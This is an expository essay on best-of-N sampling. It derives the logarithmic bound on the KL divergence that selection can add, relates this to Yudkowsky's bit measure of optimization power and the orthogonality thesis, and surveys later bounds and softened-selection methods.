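# Best-of-N selection and the logarithmic limit on what selection alone can add

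## Sampling, selecting and counting optimization in bits

Best-of-N sampling gets better output from a random process without altering the process. The user draws N candidates, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers use it with language models, which can give a different answer on every run. Selection can shift the output away from what the process would otherwise have produced, but the maximum shift grows only with the logarithm of N. That limit bears on a philosophical argument about which combinations of ability and purpose a machine could have.

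Suppose we have a predictor with no goal of its own, such as a language model, write a thousand plans. We score each plan by an objective U, such as the number of paperclips it would yield, and carry out the plan with the highest score. The whole system then acts like an agent that wants paperclips. If we changed U to count hospital beds, the system would act like an agent that wants hospital beds, even though the predictor is the same.

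Stuart Armstrong describes a close relative of this construction in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He imagines attaching an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately, to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to and takes the one that best serves G. Armstrong argues that the two together make up a superintelligence with goal G. He offers this as evidence for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to hold that nobody could build an Oracle, or that skill at prediction disappears when the goal changes. Armstrong thinks the thesis is trivial for AIs that run on an explicit utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome, because a programmer can simply write in a different formula.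 Neural networks have no such formula to replace. The Oracle construction avoids this problem by adding a place for the goal outside the Oracle, so it works however complicated the Oracle is internally.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online wiki, gives a reason the method should work as well for paperclips as for anything else. How many paperclips a policy would produce is a question of fact, and so is which policy would produce a great many. Neither answer depends on whether paperclips are worth having. On this view, an agent that pursues a goal is as tractable as the goal itself. Some goals are ruled out because nobody could compute how to reach them (the article's example is forcing a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state to zero), but making paperclips is not one of them.

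Even if the construction succeeds, it is unclear how much of the competence comes from the predictor and how much from U. Both are necessary. A thousand draws from a generator of random letters would contain no workable plan, however exact U is, and if a lottery replaced U, the winning plan would be of the predictor's ordinary quality and serve no particular goal. Ranking plans by the paperclips they would yield also requires a way to predict the yield. In Armstrong's version, the Oracle predicts it, while the human-level AI lists the actions and ranks them. In the sampling version, the predictor lists the plans, and the yield predictions have to come with U or from a second use of the predictor. Measuring each part's contribution therefore requires some definitions and a unit.

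### The terms, with a small example

The *proposal distribution*, also called the base policy or reference policy, is the fixed sampler that produces the candidates. P(x) is the probability that a single draw gives output x, and *coverage* is the total probability of the good outputs. The *selector* is the rule that picks one candidate, usually the one with the highest score. A score is a *proxy score* when it differs from what people want, as a model's estimate of human approval differs from the approval itself. *Best-of-N* makes N independent draws from P and keeps the one with the highest score.

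Run the whole procedure many times and its outputs follow a new distribution, Q. The *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x) is the number of times more likely an output is after selection than before it. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of that ratio, with the average taken over the new distribution:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log [Q(x) / P(x)]

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in *bits* and natural logarithms give it in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

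Suppose a sampler writes a bad plan with probability 0.5, a fair plan with probability 0.4 and a good plan with probability 0.1, and the selector ranks them correctly. With N = 2, the result is bad only if both draws are bad, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. The probability that neither draw is good is 0.9² = 0.81, so the result is fair with probability 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 and good with probability 0.19.

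| Plan | Before, P | After, Q | Density ratio | Q × ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.173 |
| Fair | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.188 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.122 |

The last column adds up to 0.137 nats, or about 0.2 bits. By comparison, a selector that keeps drawing until it gets a good plan takes ten draws on average. Its output is always good, so the density ratio for good plans is 10 and the KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats (3.3 bits).

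KL divergence is zero when selection changes nothing and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to an output that P never produces, but selection can't cause this because it only picks from outputs the sampler has already drawn. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the change is for better or worse. A selector that rejected every plan until it got a bad one would move the distribution by exactly one bit, and that number wouldn't show that the plans had become worse.

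### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

In this debate, counting optimization in bits goes back to a blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008). It begins with a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle, so whoever designed the car hit a very small target in a very large space. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the achievement by how small the target is.

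The recipe needs an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a *reference measure*, which assigns a size to any set of outcomes. (If the outcomes are finite in number, counting them will do.) Take the outcome that the process achieved, collect every outcome at least as good, and find what share of the whole space they occupy. The *optimization power* is minus the logarithm of that share:

optimization power of x = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as x)

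*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a small example in which the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because it falls in the top quarter. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a fuller statement published six weeks after the first, Yudkowsky said that the reference measure should describe how probable the outcomes would be without optimization. The bits then measure how much the result would surprise an observer who believed that no optimizer was present.

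The measure uses only the ranking of solutions, so bits do not convert into value at a fixed rate. *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and says nobody need fear that AI. A reply to the post gives another example. If half of all solutions reach 99 per cent of the highest possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and a hundred more add almost nothing.

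Readers' most persistent complaint in 2008 was that the measure ignores the number of trials. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's first post, observed that if the measure ignores evaluations, time and resources, the best optimizer will usually be exhaustive search, which tries everything and requires no intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, objected that the size of a target is a poor guide to the difficulty of hitting it. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the slopes lead elsewhere. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of making a vector as short as possible, which gets no harder as dimensions are added, even though the number of bits grows. If the vectors fill a ball, landing within a tenth of the radius from the centre counts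 as 3.3 bits in one dimension and 332 bits in a hundred, although the same downhill search works in both.

Yudkowsky replied that the critics had conflated the optimization power in a result, the effort that a problem seems to demand, and intelligence. He defined intelligence as efficient optimization and proposed to measure it by dividing optimization power by the resources used, so exhaustive search can score high on power and very low on intelligence. Legg still objected that Yudkowsky had introduced bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could reach an enormous score. This seems right as a criticism of using bits to grade minds. It is a much weaker criticism of using them to measure how far a result lies from what would have happened by default, which is the only use of bits that an analysis of best-of-N requires.

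In a remark that applies directly to the sampler, Yudkowsky replied that searching in a particular order is somewhat like having a measure that puts large chunks of its mass on the places searched first. A person who looks for lost keys in the likeliest spots already has something like a proposal distribution. Finding the keys on the hall table is worth very few bits measured against that distribution, but many measured against every location in the house. Legg had pointed out earlier in the discussion that if all the options are sorted by desirability, finding the best one only requires taking the first item on the list, but whoever sorted the list has already solved the problem. Any amount of the work can be built into the reference measure in this way, which leaves correspondingly fewer bits to credit to the selector.

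Armstrong raised the same problem when he asked what exactly "a million random tries" means, since that depends on the distribution the tries are drawn from. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* were still arguing about it eleven years later. One of them compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. If the default chance is one in two in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, the same taco counts as 1 bit of optimization or 20, and the commenter concluded that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem". Yudkowsky had noticed a version of this difficulty in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he wrote that solutions that look obvious to a human judge seem to deserve little credit because the judge already gives them a high probability, even if a chimpanzee would never have found them.

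### KL divergence as a count of optimization

Armstrong's question has a definite answer when the sampler runs on a computer. A random try is one draw from the proposal distribution, and anyone can see what happens without optimization by running the sampler without the selector. This is only a choice of baseline, and it counts whatever went into making the sampler as zero bits.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's first post, anon15, had already suggested turning the reference measure into a probability distribution and computing a KL divergence from it. The idea later came into use in machine learning. In a post on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it), OpenAI needed a way to tell when a language model had been optimized too far for a proxy score. The average of the true objective under Q measures how well the optimization has gone, and the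 KL divergence between Q and P measures how much of it has taken place. Researchers can use the two together to see where the true objective stops improving as selection gets harder.

The link with Yudkowsky's measure takes two lines. Let the sampler run until an output lands in some target set S, and keep that output. Inside S every output becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/P(S), and outside S nothing survives. The average log of the density ratio is therefore just

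KL(Q‖P) = −log P(S)

If S contains every outcome at least as good as some threshold, this is Yudkowsky's formula for an outcome at the threshold, with the proposal distribution as the reference measure. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits of optimization, or 13.8 nats, and a million draws on average. For a blind sampler, the bit count also gives Tyler's missing number of trials, since hitting a target of b bits takes 2 to the power b draws on average. A search that exploits some slope in the landscape can need fewer draws, but KL divergence doesn't measure that difference.

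The two measures treat luck differently. Yudkowsky's formula scores a single outcome, so a lucky draw counts as optimization even when nothing was selected. In the three-plan example, one draw with no selection averages 0.73 bits of optimization power. KL divergence compares whole distributions and correctly gives zero in this case. It also answers a statistical objection that a reader raised in a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. The reader wrote that adding up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the observed one repeats a familiar fault of p-values, and that it is better to compare the probability of the actual result with and without an optimizer. The ratio of those two probabilities is the density ratio, and KL divergence is the average of its logarithm.

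KL divergence also puts different optimization methods on one scale. Reinforcement learning changes the sampler itself by training it on the score. OpenAI found that in tasks such as summarization it could typically go about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, a distance that would take best-of-N around 60,000 draws. OpenAI adds that for small amounts of optimization, best-of-N gets more out of each nat than reinforcement learning does. The scale does not measure how much computation the scoring takes. A selector that tosses a coin between two plans has the same upper limit as one that simulates a century of consequences before choosing, because both choose from two draws.

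For N draws that ceiling is log N nats, so each further bit of selection requires twice as many draws. People have drawn three lessons from this limit. One is that the proposal distribution supplies nearly all the competence, because a selector that can add only a few nats will find good plans only if the sampler already produces them fairly often. Another is that the selector's few bits matter more than their number suggests, because they determine which goal the competence serves. The third is that the limit applies only to *one-shot selection*, a single choice among complete candidates from a sampler that does not change. On this view, *adaptive search*, in which earlier scores alter what the sampler proposes next, can go much further.

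## The limit and its proof

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which candidate wins. We can therefore replace each output's score by its rank u, the probability that a single draw scores no higher. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as nine-tenths of the sampler's outputs. We assume for now that two draws never tie. The rank of a single draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because half of all draws land in the top half, a tenth land in the top tenth, and so on. This is true of any sampler and any score, so the same calculation applies to all of them.

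The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the winner's probability density at rank u:

N · u^(N−1)

A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the density ratio. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the new distribution:

KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · [log N + (N−1)·log u] du

The log N passes through the integral unchanged. The rest is N−1 times the winner's average value of log u, and integration by parts gives −1/N for that average. The result is

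KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The formula subtracts (N−1)/N from log N because best-of-N does not always return an output from the top 1/N of the distribution. A selector that always did would make each of those outputs N times more likely, and its KL divergence would be exactly log N. OpenAI remarks that one might naively guess this value, since best-of-N does something like taking the top of the distribution. With large N, however, all the draws miss the top 1/N about 37 per cent of the time, and the winner then comes from lower down. The subtracted term approaches one nat as N grows.

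| Draws, N | KL in nats | KL in bits | log₂ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 9.97 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 18.5 | 19.9 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

Increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million raises the limit by 6.9 nats, and raising it by another 6.9 means going from a million to a billion, which takes a thousand times as many additional draws.

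### A ceiling for every selector

The derivation assumed that the selector ranks candidates by a score, but the log N ceiling holds for any selection rule that returns one of the N draws.

Take any event that a single draw satisfies with probability p, for instance that the plan would work. The selector can return a working plan only if at least one of the N draws is a working plan. With independent draws, all N fail with probability (1−p)^N, so

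probability of a working plan after selection ≤ 1 − (1−p)^N ≤ N·p

The final step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If one plan in a million works, a selector given a thousand plans has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning one that works, however well it chooses.

Let the event be that the output is some particular x. The inequality becomes Q(x) ≤ N·P(x), so selection can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was under P. The logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is therefore at most log N for every x, and so is its average, the KL divergence. The N·p bound holds even if the draws aren't independent. When a language model writes ten plans in a single response, each plan may influence the next, but if each plan taken by itself follows P, selection still can't raise the probability of any output more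 than tenfold.

When the draws are independent, the slightly lower limit of log N − (N−1)/N also applies to every selector. If a set of outputs has probability t under the sampler, no selector can give it a probability above 1 − (1−t)^N. Best-of-N without ties reaches this maximum for the top-scoring share t of outputs, for every t. Any other selector must spread its probability at least as widely over the sampler's outputs. A wider spread means a smaller KL divergence, so no selector can have a larger divergence than best-of-N without ties.

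The ceiling limits how much selection can raise an output's probability, but no similar limit applies to how much selection can lower it. A selector that recognises unwanted outputs returns one only when all N draws are unwanted. If 1 per cent of the sampler's outputs are unwanted, two draws reduce the rate to one in 10,000 and three draws to one in a million. Removing the unwanted outputs altogether takes only 0.01 nats, since the remaining outputs each become about 1 per cent more likely. Selection needs many more draws to find rare successes than to avoid common faults.

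### From an equality to an upper bound

For several years researchers treated log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) to measure how far they had optimized against a learned score. They credited it to an appendix of a 2020 paper on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues. They fitted their curves on data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and tested them at N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The 2021 paper on WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question-answerer, also assumed the equality.

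Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin, with heads scored above tails. Best-of-N returns tails only if all N tosses are tails, which has probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the probability of returning heads rises from 1/2 toward 1, so the KL divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At N = 10 the true value is 0.685 nats and the formula gives 1.40. At N = 1,000 the true value is still about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91.

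The derivation fails here because it assumed no ties. Two tosses that both come up heads are the same output, so choosing between them changes nothing. The three-plan example in the previous section also allowed ties, and its KL divergence at N = 2 was 0.137 nats, where the formula gives 0.193. OpenAI stated the formula on the condition that the sampler has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a probability above zero. No language model strictly meets this condition, because every text that a model can write has some positive probability. The formula's accuracy for a language model therefore depends on whether those probabilities are small enough to ignore.

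Beirami and colleagues bound the formula's error. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ nats. For a model whose likeliest answer has a probability of one in a billion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is accurate when N²δ is far below 1, because repeated draws are then very unlikely. This condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. In their calculations for samplers with L equally likely outputs, the formula stays accurate as long as N is well below L, and the true KL divergence levels off once N reaches about L.

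Once N is large compared with one divided by the probability of the best output, the sampler has almost certainly produced that output, and further draws add nothing. The KL divergence then stays near −log of that output's probability while the formula keeps rising, so the error grows without limit. The KL divergence can also rise unevenly. In one constructed example with 200 possible outputs, the best has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the second best 1 in 1,000 and the third best 1 in 10. The KL divergence levels off each time one of these outputs has almost certainly been drawn, and rises again when N is large enough to reach the next better one, at around 1,000 and 100,000 draws.

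In practice, this matters for short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT, a language model from Google, on a few prompts chosen to show the effect. On "What is the capital of France?", which leaves the model little room for variety, the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 draws. The formula should be nearly exact for long open-ended answers, where the model rarely produces the same text twice.

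They also propose a way to estimate the true KL divergence from the probability that the sampler gave to the selected output. The general inequality already gives a rough estimate. An output with base probability ε can end with a probability of at most 1−(1−ε)^N, so its density ratio is at most (1−(1−ε)^N)/ε, and averaging the logarithm of this bound over selected outputs gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. For rare outputs this bound is too high by almost one nat, and their refined estimator removes the excess. They conjecture that the refined estimate never falls below the true value on average. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but they have not proved it.

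The correction favours best-of-N, which achieved its gains with fewer nats of KL divergence than earlier papers reported. The limit on selection still holds, because the true divergence is never above the formula's value.

### Other measures of distance

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same upper bound with an argument that also covers infinite sets of outputs and tied scores. Mroueh replaces each rank u with −log(1−u), which for a single draw follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. The score of a draw is then a non-decreasing function of an exponential variable, and the winner's score is the same function of the largest of N such variables. The KL divergence between the largest of N exponentials and a single one is exactly log N − (N−1)/N.

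The last step uses the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Applying the same function to samples from two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so converting the exponentials back into scores, and the scores into outputs, gives the upper bound. The bound becomes an equality when the conversion loses no information, which happens when every output has a unique score and the scores vary continuously. For a coin, the conversion reduces a continuous range of values to two faces, losing nearly all the information.

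This argument also works for other measures of the distance between two distributions. The table gives several of Mroueh's upper bounds, with their values for 10 and 1,000 draws.

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-N | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log N − (N−1)/N | 1.40 | 5.91 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | N − 1 − log N | 6.70 | 992 |
| Chi-squared | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 4.26 | 499 |
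| Total variation | N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)) | 0.697 | 0.992 |
| Hellinger distance | 2(1−√N)²/(N+1) | 0.85 | 1.87 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | log[N^α/(α(N−1)+1)]/(α−1) | 1.66 (α = 2) | 6.22 (α = 2) |

The logarithmic limit is specific to KL divergence and its close relatives. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, so it can't exceed 1. At a thousand draws it can reach 0.992, so the two distributions can be almost completely different by this measure while the KL divergence is under 6 nats. The KL divergence in the opposite direction grows almost in proportion to N, because it averages over the original distribution and so gives heavy weight to the ordinary outputs that selection has made extremely improbable. The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α that controls how much weight the largest density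 ratios receive. As α goes to 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is at most log N.

### Yudkowsky's bits for the same selection

The exponential variable in Mroueh's proof, −log(1−u), is Yudkowsky's optimization power in nats, with the sampler as the reference measure, because 1−u is the share of the sampler's outputs that are at least as good as the one in question. This makes it easy to calculate the average optimization power of best-of-N.

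Imagine N light bulbs whose lifetimes are exponential with a mean of one year. While all N are burning, the wait for the first failure averages 1/N years. Exponential lifetimes have no memory, so the wait for the next failure averages 1/(N−1) years, and so on until the last bulb, which on average burns alone for a full year. The longest lifetime therefore has the average

H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

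which mathematicians call the Nth harmonic number. With a thousand draws it is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits. The KL divergence for the same selection is 8.5 bits.

The figure of log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits, lies between Yudkowsky's average and the KL divergence. His average is higher because his measure has no upper limit. About once in a thousand runs, the best of a thousand draws lies in the top millionth of the sampler's outputs, and his formula gives at least 20 bits. The density ratio never exceeds 1,000, so no run can add more than log₂ 1,000 bits under KL divergence. For large N, such runs raise his average above log N by 0.58 nats (Euler's constant), or 0.83 bits. KL divergence is below log N by almost one nat, or 1.44 bits, because the winner often comes from outside the top 1/N. Together, these differences account for the gap of 2.3 bits.

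The gap between the two measures hardly changes as N increases, so when N is large, an extra draw adds about the same amount to both. They start at different values because Yudkowsky's measure counts luck, so it averages 1 nat at N = 1, where the KL divergence is zero.

### How much winning each nat buys

A selector could use nats on changes that don't improve quality. One test of how efficiently best-of-N uses them is the *win rate*, the probability that the selected output scores higher than a single fresh draw from the sampler, with a tie counting as half a win. If best-of-N gets N draws and its opponent gets one, each of the N+1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1). This probability is 67 per cent for two draws, 91 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. Beirami and colleagues proved that N/(N+1) is an upper bound when outputs can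 repeat. In their coin example, the win rate never exceeds 75 per cent because a fresh toss ties with heads half the time.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. The answer is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the sampler's probability for each output by e^(c·u) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here u is the output's rank, and a larger c means stronger selection. Best-of-N comes very close to this optimum. The difference is greatest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7 per cent of comparisons and the optimal tilt would win about 67.6 per cent. Both figures assume continuous scores, which is reasonable when a model has a vast number of possible answers.

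The two distributions agree because they have almost the same shape near u = 1, where nearly all the winners are when N is large. Best-of-N multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to u^(N−1), which in that region is almost the same function as an exponential tilt with c = N−1. Sampling and ranking therefore comes close to the best possible method without requiring an estimate of the KL divergence. However, win rate counts a narrow victory the same as an overwhelming one, so this result doesn't show how much reward each nat gains. Gui and colleagues add that two models at the same KL divergence can behave very differently. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect.

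### Softened selection

Best-of-N has only one setting, the whole number N, and its smallest step, from one draw to two, already goes up to 0.19 nats. Always taking the highest score also makes the method sensitive to errors in a proxy score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version with a second setting, β. The selector still makes N draws, but it picks one at random, giving a candidate with score r a probability proportional to e^(βr). At β = 0 all candidates have equal chances, so selection has no effect. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

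If β stays fixed while N increases, the output distribution approaches the sampler's distribution reweighted by e^(βr). This target has the highest average score possible at its KL divergence from the sampler. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from the target to the method's output shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It gives the example of a sampler with three possible outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-N stays clearly below the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence until N is about 50, while adjusting β can bring the soft version close to it.

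A softened selector still returns one of the N draws, so the general ceiling applies to it, but a small β should keep it well below that ceiling. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved a bound for scores between 0 and 1:

KL ≤ log [N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−β))]

A candidate is most likely to be picked when its own score is 1 and all the others score 0, with probability 1/(1 + (N−1)e^(−β)). Multiplying this by N gives the largest possible density ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the bound. The bound is zero at β = 0 and approaches log N as β increases. If N increases instead, it approaches β. With β = 2 and N = 1,000, it is 1.99 nats, compared with 5.91 for best-of-N.

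The true figure can be much smaller still. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that soft best-of-N is never further from the sampler than its tilted target. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β = 2, that target is only 0.15 nats away, so soft best-of-N cannot exceed 0.15 nats however many draws it uses. Aminian's bound is much higher because it depends only on N, β and the range of the scores, not on whether the high scores go to common or rare outputs. Phan and colleagues calculated the exact KL divergence in an example with eight possible outputs and found that it was much larger when the high scores went to rare ones.

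Their paper also gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-N that users can estimate from the candidates' scores alone. The estimate is log N minus the entropy of the selector's probabilities of picking each candidate in a batch, averaged over many batches. The entropy is log N when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one candidate is certain to be picked. The bound exceeds the KL divergence of the tilted target by less than log 2 (0.69 nats) at every N, and a numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats. Unlike Aminian's result, this one doesn't require the scores to have a limited range.

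Soft best-of-N is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each candidate's β·r and picking the candidate with the highest total. Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, use exponential noise instead. For scores between 0 and 1, they show that the KL divergence from the sampler is at most the smaller of log N and β²/2, and that their method approaches the tilted target exponentially fast in N. In the three-output example with β = 2 and ten draws, the KL divergence from the target to the method's output is about 0.0004 nats, against 0.006 for the Gumbel version. Faster convergence helps only if the target is a good one, and they warn that it may not be when the proxy score is badly wrong.

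### Drawing until something is good enough

Instead of fixing N in advance, one can keep drawing until an output's score reaches a threshold, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of the sampler's outputs meets the threshold, the average number of draws is 1/w, and the KL divergence is exactly log(1/w), as in the derivation of Yudkowsky's formula in the previous section. The win rate is 1 − w/2, because the accepted output beats every output below the threshold and, on average, half of those that meet it.

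| Method | Average draws | KL in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Draw until in the top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% |
| Draw until in the top 24.6% | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% |

For the same number of draws, the threshold moves the distribution further and wins more often than best-of-N. At the same KL divergence as best-of-10, it wins less often but needs fewer than half as many draws. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that, in general, best-of-N is better for staying close to the original model, while the threshold is better for getting the highest score from a given amount of computation.

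In practice, the user has to choose the threshold without knowing w, and the number of draws varies widely from run to run. With w = 0.1, about one run in 24 takes more than 30 draws. The user can at least estimate the KL divergence, log(1/w), afterwards. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the first acceptable output was draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals log(1/w) on average.

Selection still needs exponentially many draws when it can stop early. Suppose the stopping rule can depend on past draws but not future ones, and returns one of the draws it has seen. For any event of probability p, the expected number of draws that satisfy it is then p times the expected total number of draws. The probability of returning such a draw can't be higher than that, so the density ratio is at most the expected number of draws. This is the earlier inequality with an average in place of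 N, and the threshold method reaches the limit exactly. No such rule can therefore gain k bits with fewer than 2^k draws on average. Ten bits take about a thousand draws, and 40 bits take about a trillion. A computer that generated and scored a billion candidates a second would need about 37 years to gain 60 bits, and more than 37,000 years to gain 70.

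## The view that the proposal distribution supplies nearly all the optimization

Seventy bits is very little compared with the difference between a useful page of text and a random one. Suppose a sampler picks words at random from a 20,000-word dictionary. Producing one particular five-word sentence would take about 71 bits of selection, or 100,000 years on a computer that generates and scores a billion candidates a second. A language model writes sensible five-word sentences on its first try. On this view, when best-of-N returns a good page after a thousand draws, the sampler must have supplied nearly all the optimization, and the selector makes only a small final adjustment.

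### Dividing the bits

Suppose that the good outputs have total probability m under the reference measure and p under the sampler. Then

log(1/m) = log(p/m) + log(1/p)

The left-hand side is the optimization needed to get from the reference measure to certain success. The sampler contributes log(p/m), because it succeeds p/m times as often as the reference measure. The selector contributes the remaining log(1/p).

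This arithmetic holds for any values of m and p. It becomes an argument about competence once we add the limit on selection. N draws can raise the probability of success from p to at most N·p, so the selector can add at most log N. If log(1/p) is much larger than log N, the system usually fails.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits to specify, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 3,122 bits. Suppose 2³⁰⁰ of the possible answers (about 10⁹⁰) are acceptable. A generator of random tokens would write an acceptable answer with probability 2⁻²⁸²². If a language model does so once in a thousand tries, it supplies about 2,812 of the 2,822 bits and leaves 10 for selection. The model therefore supplies about 14 bits per token, and selection supplies about a twentieth of a bit.

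A selector that keeps drawing until it finds an acceptable answer supplies all 10 bits. Best-of-1,000 supplies 9.3 bits, because sometimes none of the 1,000 answers is acceptable.

With more draws the selector can make do with a weaker sampler, but the split hardly moves:

| Sampler's success rate | Average draws needed | Bits from the sampler | Bits from selection | Selection's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
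| 1 in 10 | 10 | 2,819 | 3.3 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,812 | 10.0 | 0.35% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 2,802 | 19.9 | 0.71% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 2,792 | 29.9 | 1.06% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 2,782 | 39.9 | 1.41% |

The user would need about 10⁴²⁵ draws for selection to supply half of the total. The assumed number of acceptable answers also makes little difference to selection's share. At a success rate of one in a thousand, selection would supply 0.32 per cent of the total if only one answer were acceptable and 0.40 per cent if 2⁶⁰⁰ were.

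The sampler's bits also take less computation to use. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, while the program has to optimize every game separately. Developers likewise train a language model once, and every later answer benefits. The selector needs another thousand draws for each answer to supply its ten bits.

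### Why selection scales badly

John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) makes a similar argument about finding people for very hard projects. An employer who wants someone with above-median mathematical skill needs one bit of search, since half the population qualifies. Requiring above-median writing skill as well brings the search to about two bits, since roughly one person in four has both. With k bits of requirements, the employer has to test about 2^k people to find one who meets them all.

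Wentworth estimates that testing everyone in the world would give at most about 34 bits of selection, using a round figure of ten billion people (the exact logarithm is 33.2). For his example project, genetically engineering a manticore (a mythical beast), he would want perhaps 20 bits of skill in developmental biology and morphogenesis alone. About one person in a million has that much skill, or about 10,000 people worldwide. Thirteen more requirements, each of which only half of the remaining candidates meet, would leave about one person.

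Training is not subject to this limit, at least in principle. The time needed to teach two unrelated skills is the sum of the times for each, whereas the number of people an employer must test to find someone with both is the product of the numbers for each. Suppose a job requires ten independent skills, each found in one person in ten. A recruiter would have to test ten billion people to expect one match, but a teacher would have to give only ten courses. In the accounting above, training counts as part of the sampler because it changes the population that candidates come from.

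Wentworth qualifies the argument. Skills are correlated, so a list of requirements amounts to fewer bits than the sum of its entries, though he thinks the correlations are too weak to stop the exponential growth. He also concedes that most institutions don't know how to train people well. Systematic training needs a test of whether it is working, and anyone who has such a test can use it to select instead, which is probably cheaper if the job requires only a few bits. He offers this as one theory of why schools and companies mostly select rather than train.

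A reader who reviewed the post later suggested selecting for the one quality that is hard to teach and training for the others. This is a sensible way to use a few bits of selection, and it weakens the view that selection is only a finishing touch. Ten bits would accomplish a lot if the sampler were good at everything except one rare property that the selector could recognise.

Quality can grow even more slowly than the number of bits. *The power of selection*, a blog post, considers the case where quality is normally distributed. A one-in-a-thousand result is then 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a one-in-a-million result is 4.7. Going from a thousand draws to a million therefore gains about 1.6 standard deviations. Raising the sampler's mean by that amount, with the spread unchanged, would produce the same gain with only a thousand draws.

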